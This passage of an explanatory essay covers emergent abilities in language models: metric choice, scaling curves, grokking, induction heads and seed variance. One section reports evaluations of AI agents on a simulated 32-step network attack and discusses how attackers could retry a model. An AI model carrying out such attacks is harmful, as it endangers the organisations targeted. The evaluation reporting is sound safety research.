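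The best-known popular claim about emergence also concerned training data. In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google model had taught itself Bengali, a language it had supposedly not been trained to know. James Manyika, a Google executive, said on the programme that after a little prompting in Bengali, the model could translate all of Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, replied that PaLM's training data already contained Bengali. The share was tiny, but PaLM trained on so much text that even 0.01 per cent of it would be 78 million tokens.

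After that correction, the claim is only that nobody had set out to teach the model to translate Bengali. This is emergence only in the looser sense, which *Large Language Models and Emergence* also finds in studies of numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning. Google showed no scaling curve for Bengali on the programme, so the story was not evidence of a jump.

BIG-Bench's questions in Persian are a better test of how data and scale combine. PaLM succeeded on them with 62 billion parameters, but its smallest version, with 8 billion, failed despite having the same training data. GPT-3 and LaMDA had enough compute but different data, and also failed. Wei and colleagues concluded that the task required both PaLM's dataset and 62 billion parameters, so a forecaster would have needed to know about the training data as well as the planned compute.

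### Loss improved while the scores stayed flat

Wei and colleagues also checked whether small models were improving during the flat part of the curve. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores were close to random up to about 10²² FLOP, and measured the loss on the correct answers. The loss improved on all six tasks, so the models were getting better with scale even while their scores stayed close to random.

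For the three tasks in which the model writes its own answer, the loss fell steadily, then faster from the scale where the score began to rise sharply. This undermines the simplest version of the argument, that smaller models show no sign of the abilities larger ones will have.

The three multiple-choice tasks are harder to interpret, because the loss on the wrong answers fell as well. This can happen even though the probabilities for each question add up to one. For example, with two questions of two options each, a small model might give the right option a probability of 0.99 on the first question and 0.01 on the second. Its average loss is then 2.31 on both the right options and the wrong ones. If a larger model gives every option 0.5, both averages fall to 0.69. The larger model is no longer confidently wrong on the second question, but it is no better at picking the right answer. In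 the real data, the losses on the right and wrong options diverged only at a larger scale, and the score then rose.

A flat average can also hide opposite trends. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) grouped questions by difficulty and found that, as models grew, performance at first got worse on hard questions and better on easy ones. Both trends then reversed, and for a while they roughly cancelled out.

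Wei and colleagues did not think their finding explained emergence away. They scored three writing tasks with rules that give partial credit, and the jump remained under every rule that BIG-Bench provided. They also pointed out that the falling loss had not let them predict the scale at which the score would rise. In a later reply to critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gave three reasons for interest in emergence, none of which requires a jump: emergent abilities are hard to predict from the scaling curves of small models, trainers do not specify them, and nobody has tested every possible task.

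### A re-analysis of open models

All of these curves come from a handful of model families, mostly built by large companies. For *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) used a much larger collection, the results of 1,186 models taken in January 2024 from the Open LLM Leaderboard. This public website ran every model through the same six benchmarks. The models ranged from 10 million to 180 billion parameters. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted a smooth curve relating score to size, adjusting for the model's architecture.

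Most of the curves had no flat stretch at the beginning, which Sun and colleagues took as evidence against sudden emergence. Scores on school mathematics problems rose in a nearly straight line. The MMLU curve was an exception and did not start to rise until about 1.3 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the largest models scored lower than the smallest. Several of the curves became irregular above about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers described performance there as less predictable. Much the same analysis of a smaller set of 65 models gave broadly similar results.

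The models are less varied than their number suggests. More than half have the architecture of Meta's Llama, and 63% are fine-tuned, meaning that their makers trained an existing model further. A fifth of the collection has between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters, which suggests that hundreds of the models descend from the same few originals. Only about 2% have between 35 and 80 billion parameters, so the irregular curves at large sizes may reflect a shortage of models as much as any real unpredictability.

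Fitting one smooth curve to many model families can also hide sudden jumps. If one family jumps at 3 billion parameters, another at 10 billion and another at 40 billion, the average will rise gradually even though no single family did. This is a realistic possibility, because GPT-3 and LaMDA began to improve sharply at different scales on the same arithmetic test. The collection also left out Gopher and Chinchilla, which supplied much of the original evidence. The re-analysis is good evidence that there is no common size at which language models acquire these skills, but it can't rule out sharp changes within one family.

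For safety, the best model also matters more than the average one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used the same leaderboard to estimate an upper limit on the scores models can reach with a given amount of training compute, then checked these limits against newer models, including releases from late 2025. The limits held on most tasks, with the exception of a set of difficult mathematics problems, on which several of the newer models scored well above the limit.

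## Re-scoring the same answers with different metrics

Wei and colleagues had found that a model's loss on the correct answers could improve while its score stayed flat. In April 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues used this kind of gap to explain emergence in general. They argued that a language model may improve at a task gradually but appear to jump because researchers score its answers with an all-or-nothing rule, or ask too few questions to catch the rare successes of small models. Their paper won one of the two main-track awards for outstanding papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which had received 13,300 submissions (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, 2023).

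### From a smooth loss to a sudden rise in the score

The derivation starts from scaling laws. Suppose that within one family of models the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss falls as N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and another smooth decline would work just as well.

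Since loss is a negative logarithm, undoing the logarithm gives the model's probability for the right token:

p = exp(−loss)

As the loss falls smoothly towards zero, p rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that the right answer is L tokens long and the tester uses exact match, so the model scores only if it gets every token right. If its chance on each token is p, regardless of how it did on the others, the chances multiply:

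exact match ≈ p^L

The tester could instead use token edit distance, which is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Leaving aside answers of the wrong length, this is just the number of wrong tokens. Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so on average

expected errors ≈ L(1 − p)

Edit distance changes in proportion to p, whereas the exact-match score is p raised to a power. The table shows the difference for a 20-token answer. The model sizes are invented, based on the assumptions that the smallest model has 100 million parameters and that loss falls with the square root of size.

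| Parameters (billions) | Chance of getting each token right (p) | Exact match | Expected errors out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 18 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 480 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

Between the first two models, the number of errors falls from ten to four, the largest improvement in the table, but exact match accuracy barely changes. Exact match accuracy rises steeply later, when only a few errors remain.

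Under this formula, longer answers move the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it steeper, because p^L equals exp(−L × loss), so a model needs a loss L times lower to get the same score. With the invented numbers above, it takes 400 times as many parameters to do as well on a 20-token answer as on a single token. A graph that covers a fixed range of sizes may therefore show only the top of the curve for short answers, but both the flat part and the rise for long ones. Miranda said in a 2024 interview that the exponential can produce a jump even when the answer is one token long.

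### Two assumptions in the derivation

The formula for exact match assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is false, but defend it as an approximation that gives curves of the right general shape. The approximation can be far off when errors cluster. Suppose a model gets every token right in half of its 20-token answers and every token wrong in the other half. Its per-token accuracy and exact-match score are both 0.5, whereas the formula predicts an exact-match score of about one in a million. If errors always clustered this way, exact match and edit distance would give the same curve, and switching between them would not remove a jump.

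The derivation also assumes that the loss on the task falls smoothly, which scaling laws show only for text in general. We can check this assumption on three-digit addition, where GPT-3's accuracy rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest versions. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit rose from about 43% to 93%, and the loss per digit fell elevenfold. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, the same increase in compute would lower the loss on general text by only about 12%.

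For addition, the formula turns a tenfold jump into roughly a doubling, which is still far faster than anyone would have guessed from the general loss.

### Successes too rare for a small test

A tester would need about a million questions to expect a single success from a model with an exact-match score of 0.000001. Even the one-billion-parameter model in the table, whose true score is a little over 1%, has a 69% chance of getting none right on a test of 32 questions, such as the BIG-Bench task on logical arguments, and a 31% chance on a test of 100. When that happens, the tester would plot both of the smallest models at zero, although one is about 12,000 times more likely than the other to answer a question correctly.

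Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution as the smallest difference it can show. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the resolution is 1 divided by the number of questions. They compare this to estimating how often a coin lands heads. After two tosses, the only possible estimates are 0, 0.5 and 1. Edit distance gets more information from a small test because every token contributes to the score. With 100 answers of 20 tokens each, the tester has 2,000 tokens to check instead of 100 passes or failures.

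### Marking GPT-3's sums again

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to outside users, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on both tasks jumped suddenly with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers re-scored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved steadily with size.

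"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports a test that kept exact match but used more questions. Every model, including the smallest, did better than chance. As the answers got longer, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas imply.

This is good evidence about arithmetic. The researchers changed nothing about the models, so the difference between the two curves can only come from the scoring. The larger test is perhaps more convincing, since it used the metric under which the ability had seemed absent. Small models could occasionally do these sums, but earlier testers had not asked enough questions to notice.

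But the graph has only four model sizes. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next, and a smooth line between those two can't exclude a sharp change in the gap. The researchers also didn't use the smaller models to forecast the largest model's score. They call the improvement predictable because they showed that the metric distorts scores in a predictable way, which is different from predicting an ability before anyone has trained the model.

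### Jumps across BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench for the second test because other companies had not opened their models to outside users. They reasoned that if emergence came from the models, it should appear under any reasonable metric. Using BIG-Bench's formula for breakthroughness, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics.

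A high breakthroughness score only suggests emergence, so they also checked the cases Wei identified by hand. These cases involved 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, because it would be unremarkable if most did.

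Schaeffer and colleagues also changed the metric while keeping the tasks and models the same. They used published outputs from Google's LaMDA models and picked tasks on which multiple-choice accuracy jumped. When they re-scored the same outputs with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. These tasks did not require the models to get a long chain of tokens right, and the jumps came from the threshold built into multiple-choice accuracy.

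"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also raises a statistical concern. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, though these figures multiply to 88,000. Anyone who searches that many combinations is likely to find some sharp rises by luck. Luck could explain a small rise on a short test, but it is a poor explanation for a jump as large as GPT-3's on addition problems.

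### Producing a jump on purpose

In the third test, which Miranda described as the reverse experiment, the researchers tried to make smoothly improving image models look emergent. They chose images because they knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in that field.

The researchers began with autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. The average error in the rebuilt images fell steadily as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a stricter metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and under it the networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to rebuild images. In two other experiments, with handwritten characters and handwritten digits, a network scored only if it classified every image in a group correctly. This again made smooth improvement look like a sudden jump.

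The experiment shows that a metric alone can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that "nothing in this paper should be interpreted as claiming" that emergent abilities are impossible in language models, and argued only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. They also noted that they could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, and that the best metric depends on what people want from the model.

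Later research supports this modest version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, attributes some reported cases of emergence to the choice of metric, but not all of them, because sharp transitions also occur under continuous metrics. Zhao recommends that anyone who claims emergence should first try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones and vary the prompts.

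### From smooth curves to reassurance

The public discussion was less careful. Stanford HAI's news article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) dropped the question mark from the paper's title and concluded that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. "If it emerges, we should be able to see it coming," Schaeffer told the university. Koyejo, the senior author, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the transition was "much more predictable than people give it credit for".

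Matthew Barnett, who posted the paper on the forum LessWrong in May 2023, wrote that if abilities are predictable, people can forecast dangerous capabilities instead of being taken by surprise. He saw this as a reason to build many more benchmarks and track how scores change with scale, not as proof that the danger has gone away.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, drew a stronger conclusion in a September 2024 newsletter letter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. He describes how his children, aged five and three, tried to trick him at hide-and-seek and were bad at it, and he expects AI to learn deception just as gradually. He explains the paper with a ten-digit combination lock. If the chance of getting each digit right rises slowly, the chance of opening the lock seems to jump, but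 the number of correct digits rises steadily. He concludes that as long as developers keep testing and monitoring their systems, they will have "plenty of time to spot issues in advance".

The lock illustrates the paper well, but it doesn't justify so much confidence. When the chance of getting each digit right rises from 70% to 95%, the chance of opening the lock rises from about 3% to 60%. If the harm comes from opening it, the danger grows about twentyfold while accuracy per digit rises by only about a third. Someone who measures accuracy per digit will get a warning, provided they know that the digits matter and how many there are.

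Ng's conclusion is also about time, but the horizontal axis of the paper's graphs shows the number of parameters, not dates. OpenAI increased that number more than a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

The paper does refute the inference that a model must have changed abruptly because its exact-match score was flat and then rose. The original graphs for GPT-3's arithmetic and the LaMDA tasks don't show that the models changed abruptly. But the researchers tested sums, benchmark questions and images, not dangerous capabilities, and they did not forecast the abilities of a model that did not yet exist. Their results also have no bearing on abilities that nobody has listed.

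A smooth trend gives warning of a dangerous ability only if someone chooses the right quantity before the ability arrives, measures it in smaller models, and knows what level of it is dangerous. On the last requirement, a LessWrong commenter could see that loss falls steadily but did not know at what loss a model could develop a new pathogen. Another commenter compared the claim that language models will suddenly become competent hackers at 10²⁸ FLOP with the claim that they will do so at some scale nobody can predict. Both are worrying, but the commenter found the second far worse.

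### When only the whole answer matters

Wei replied to the critics in 2023 that exact match is the right metric for many tasks. Somebody who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thought partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help anyone judge whether the model can add.

Miranda answers that schools do give partial credit. When a pupil forgets to carry a one, the teacher doesn't conclude that the pupil knows no arithmetic. The two views are compatible because they concern different decisions. A shopkeeper choosing a calculator should care only about right answers, while a teacher who wants to know whether the pupil will be able to add by next term learns more from the kind of mistake the pupil makes.

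Wei is right that partial credit involves arbitrary choices. Edit distance, for instance, counts the single-digit corrections an answer needs, not how far it is from the right number. If the right answer is 1000, then 9000 needs one correction and 999 needs four. A smooth curve under this metric shows that larger models write more of the right digits, but not that their answers get steadily closer to the true sum.

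In his reply, he agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it allowed people to predict the score they care about. He suggested testing one by measuring loss and accuracy in small models, using them to predict a large model's loss, and then converting that loss into an exact-match score. In 2023 he had not seen substantial evidence that this would work.

### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

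Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said.

Critics on LessWrong argued more bluntly that anyone who has seen a steadily rising curve can straighten it by relabelling the vertical axis. One of them noted that the designers of the original tests had chosen accuracy without thinking about scaling, whereas the metrics in the re-analysis were chosen afterwards to explain known jumps. The same critic asked what anyone had successfully predicted using edit distance in the two and a half years since.

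A defender replied that giving credit for nearly correct answers was not contrived, which seems fair. The Brier score dates from 1950, and BIG-Bench already included it, so Schaeffer and colleagues did not invent a new metric for each jump they wanted to remove. The defender also predicted that progress on most benchmarks would continue to look gradual under the same two metrics. Later models could contradict this prediction, but it concerns the shape of the curve and can't be used to work out which model will be the first to pass a given exam.

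A forecaster can use the formula to extrapolate p instead of the exact-match score. If answers are 20 tokens long, p is the twentieth root of that score. This works only if the forecaster knows the effective number of steps and the errors are roughly independent. It also fails when the model scores zero on a small test, because the twentieth root of zero is zero. The forecaster would then need more questions, or access to the model's probabilities.

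Even a good forecast of p can leave the final score very uncertain. Suppose the forecaster correctly expects p to be between 0.93 and 0.97 in the next model. For a 20-token answer, the exact-match score could then be anywhere from 23% to 54%. For a 100-token answer, it could be anywhere from 0.07% to about 5%. The longer the answer, the more accurate the forecast of p has to be to give a useful prediction of the score.

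### Long chains of steps

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thought that emergence might be partly a mirage and partly fundamental. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, he compared a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. As the athlete trains, the height of the jump grows continuously, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach who measures the height can therefore anticipate the athlete's success.

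But Barak did not think that every ability has such a convenient measure. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require several steps to go right in sequence, and one error can spoil everything after it. As models improve, the chance that all the steps succeed rises more steeply than the chance that any single step does. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the same mathematics to attribute jumps to the choice of metric, but Barak saw it as a reason to expect jumps in tasks that matter. He added that people often don't know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. They could therefore predict a model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it would solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not.

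Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to ask how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p and no error can be repaired, the number of steps at which the model has a 50% chance of success is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 steps at p = 0.99, and 693 steps at p = 0.999. The gain from 0.99 to 0.999 is less than one percentage point and would look negligible on a short test, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Near-perfect scores on short tests can therefore hide large differences in what models can do.

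Real errors don't follow the formula closely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The drop was faster partly because models were more likely to make new mistakes when their earlier ones were in the context. Making the models larger did not fix this, but models that reasoned in writing before answering were not affected.

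A forecast based on single steps can be far off. In *h1* (2025), a model solved 82.8% of single school mathematics problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of chains of two problems and 47% of chains of four. It solved 35% and 7%. The researchers concluded that long tasks need skills that a test of single steps does not measure.

There is also evidence of deviation in the other direction. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord studied models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Their results fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task. At a constant risk, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. Ord later revised this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The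 risk of failure seems to fall as a task continues, so agents do better on long tasks than the constant rate suggests.

The formula helps explain why a jump can occur, but it is unreliable for predicting when one will. It overestimated success on the chained mathematics problems and underestimated it on Ord's long tasks, and forecasters have no general rule for correcting it on a new kind of task.

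### Scoring an attack that needs every step

If a harmful task succeeds only when the model completes every step, someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know its chance of complete success. Average progress on such a task can overstate the immediate danger, because a model that always gets halfway never causes the harm. A commenter on LessWrong gave the example of an AI that can design up to 90% of a pathogen, which might do no harm, while one that can design 100% might kill everybody.

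That number should come from a large test, however, because an attacker may be able to try again. The model in the earlier table with a success rate of just over 1% has a 31% chance of recording no success in a test of 100 attempts. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts with it has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker can fail repeatedly without losing anything or alerting anyone, a capability that looks absent on a small test may already be dangerous. Retrying helps much less when defenders notice the first failure, or when the attacker can't tell a working design from a faulty one.

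Partial progress is the better measure for advance warning. The commenter who raised the pathogen example hoped researchers could find continuous metrics that rise before the final success, and thought it would be self-defeating to assume that none exist.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured one harmful task both by the number of steps completed and by whether the whole task was finished. The task is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the average number of steps completed with a budget of 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The best single run, with a larger budget, completed 22 steps, so no model had finished the attack.

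Anthropic announced its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, the model completed an average of 22 steps of the attack, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10.

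If testers had counted only complete attacks, the score would have been zero for every model until Mythos Preview, then 30%, then 60%. Testers who counted steps had a warning, because Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway on average. The simulation had no active defenders, so even a complete attack doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-protected company.

The step count was still an imperfect guide to when the first complete attack would come. If every step had been equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, an average of 16 steps would imply about 95% accuracy per step, and Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten attempts. It finished none. Ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck, but the steps clearly weren't equally hard. AISI estimated that the 22 steps completed in the best early run would take a human expert about 6 hours, out of 14 for the whole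 attack. That run had therefore covered 69% of the steps but only 43% of the estimated expert time, so the choice of partial score also changed how close the model seemed to a complete attack.

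## Training experiments and theories of sudden learning

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump, but some jumps might have another cause. To find out, researchers have trained small models, saved copies at many points in training and measured them with continuous scores. Most of these experiments follow one model through training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. The two kinds of evidence are related because more training and more parameters both lower the loss, but a sudden change during training doesn't guarantee a sudden change as models get larger, or vice versa.

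### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 2 is 5, because 5 × 2 is 10, which is 3 more than 7. The researchers worked modulo 97 and gave each number an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols didn't show that 12 comes after 11. They trained the network on half of the possible division problems and kept the rest for testing.

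The network got nearly all of the training problems right within 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of its parameters. It had very little success on the test problems until about 100,000 steps, and needed nearly a million to do as well on them as on the training problems. At first it had only memorised answers, which didn't help with new problems. Much later it had a method that worked for all the problems. The researchers called this late success grokking.

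A continuous score would have been misleading here, because the loss on the test problems got worse between about 100 and 100,000 steps before it began to fall. However, the graph has a logarithmic axis, and on a linear one the climb could take up as much as nine-tenths of the run.

Grokking also depends on the set-up. It was typical when the training set was near the minimum size the network needed to learn the rule, and with more data the training and test scores tended to rise together. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

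### Hidden progress before a jump

Steinhardt had hoped that AI researchers would develop something like Fermi's continuous measurements of a reactor, and he co-authored one attempt. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small network that had grokked modular addition computed its answers. It represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation, like adding hours by turning the hand of a clock. The researchers then measured how much of this method was present in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. The method had developed gradually while the test score stayed flat, and the score rose once the memorised answers faded.

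This is good evidence that a jump in behaviour can follow a long, measurable build-up. But the researchers knew what to measure only because they had analysed the inner workings of a network that could already do the task, which nobody can do for an ability that no model has yet.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are more relevant to language models because they form in ordinary training on text. They are a kind of attention head, a component that controls which earlier tokens influence the current prediction. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, with each name being one token. An attention head in an early layer adds information to each token about the token before it, so "Lovelace" is marked as following "Ada". The induction head, in a later layer, finds the token with that mark and makes "Lovelace" more probable as the next word. This works even for names that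 never appeared in the training data.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions, in 34 models over the course of training. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, a continuous score with no pass mark. In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared in a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed, and the change left a visible bump in the loss curve.

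When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models is mainly correlational. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a much simpler model with 19 adjustable quantities, three of which were enough to produce a very similar drop in loss.

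The choice of metric can't explain this jump, but the jump turns out to be predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for the number of parameter updates before the heads form:

updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of passages the model processes in each update, and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 and about 780 for a batch of 512. The number of parameters made no significant difference. For models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed points had a correlation of 0.986.

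A developer knows B and C before training starts, so this is a clear case of an ability that appears suddenly but predictably. However, the researchers had to observe induction heads forming in many runs to find the formula, and it doesn't cover mechanisms that nobody has identified.

They also compared several measures of the change. The right token's average rank improved slightly before accuracy did, because a model can move that token from 50,257th place to second without any gain in accuracy. But the rank changed abruptly too, so tracking it would have given only a little extra warning.

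### A threshold in the loss

These experiments concern narrow skills. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for sudden changes on ordinary benchmarks instead. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested saved copies on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, the three models followed the same curve. A small model with a lot of training did as well as a large one with less if their losses were equal.

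Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave the right option also began to improve only at the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to improve earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument would suggest, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement doesn't reflect any knowledge of the answers. On a four-option test, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores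 0.75, which is much better, although it knows no more about the questions. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

They suspect that the same thing happened in the four BIG-Bench tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps disappear. If they have read the graph's scale correctly, only the largest model beat guessing on those tasks, so the smooth curve may show smaller models becoming less overconfident rather than learning the task. This is a serious objection to the multiple-choice evidence, but it doesn't affect the re-scored arithmetic.

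Scores rose gradually after 2.2, so the change there is a bend in the curve rather than a leap. The number is specific to this training data and this way of splitting text into tokens, so another developer can't use it directly. Du and colleagues suggest a possible link with grokking, but 93% of the documents in their training data were never repeated, so the models had far less opportunity to memorise than the networks that learned modular division.

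A threshold in loss is more useful to forecasters than one in model size because a small model can reach it with enough training. The 1.5-billion-parameter run used about a twentieth as much computing time as the 32-billion-parameter run. But someone still has to train a model past the threshold to find it.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A typical scaling graph has one model for each size. But training involves chance, because the parameters start at random values and the data arrive in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in seed and size for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which first appeared in 2025.

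In one task, models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The researchers used 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned to handle longer sums and models that had not, with few in between. Following a single seed across sizes could produce a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on the seed.

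The share of runs that succeeded changed gradually, but this can look like a jump. In this invented example, a successful run scores 90%, a failed one scores 5%, and the chance of success rises with size.

| Relative size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most likely score of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 4 | 30% | 31% | 5% |
| 8 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
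| 16 | 90% | 82% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but a researcher who trains one model per size will see a single clean jump from 5% to 90% about 71% of the time. The jump is most likely at size 8, but its position depends partly on luck. A second researcher with the same budget might well find it at size 4 or 16, and each might conclude that they had found the scale the ability requires.

To check whether the clusters came from exact-match scoring, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The two clusters remained, so each model had either learned the method or failed to, and the metric explanation doesn't account for this kind of jump.

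There was also a minimum size below which every model failed. The cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly when the network reached three layers or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A model can therefore learn an ability even if it is much smaller than the model in which people first notice that ability.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then retrained the models on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 random seeds for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, nearly all the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to zero because they failed to give an answer in the required form. At 10%, they split into two clusters,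 one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run was in or near the upper cluster. The clusters at 10% were statistically clear in both loss and accuracy.

Here more of the right data had the same effect as a larger model, so a developer could make an ability appear without increasing scale. But the clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer multiple-choice questions at all. A similar difference may partly explain the threshold Du and colleagues found on MMLU, but not the one on the mathematics problems, which have no options to choose from. The Qwen models had also already learned the skill before the reset, so these runs are not the same as training from scratch.

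Because results vary randomly between training runs, a single failure in a small model is weaker evidence than it seems that models of that size can't learn an ability. Repeating the training could give advance warning, since one success would prove that the ability is learnable at that scale. In the table, a researcher would need about 114 runs at the smallest size for a 90% chance of at least one success, but only 22 at the next size up.

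### Finding where to look

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for sudden changes in a model with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. In five runs, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5 in a short stretch of training, while the loss fell smoothly. Several other word statistics changed at about the same point, which Hong and Hong take as evidence of a real reorganisation. But all of these statistics depend on counting a string as correct only if the whole of it is a word in the training text, which is again an all-or-nothing metric. Hong and Hong also tested only the production of words.

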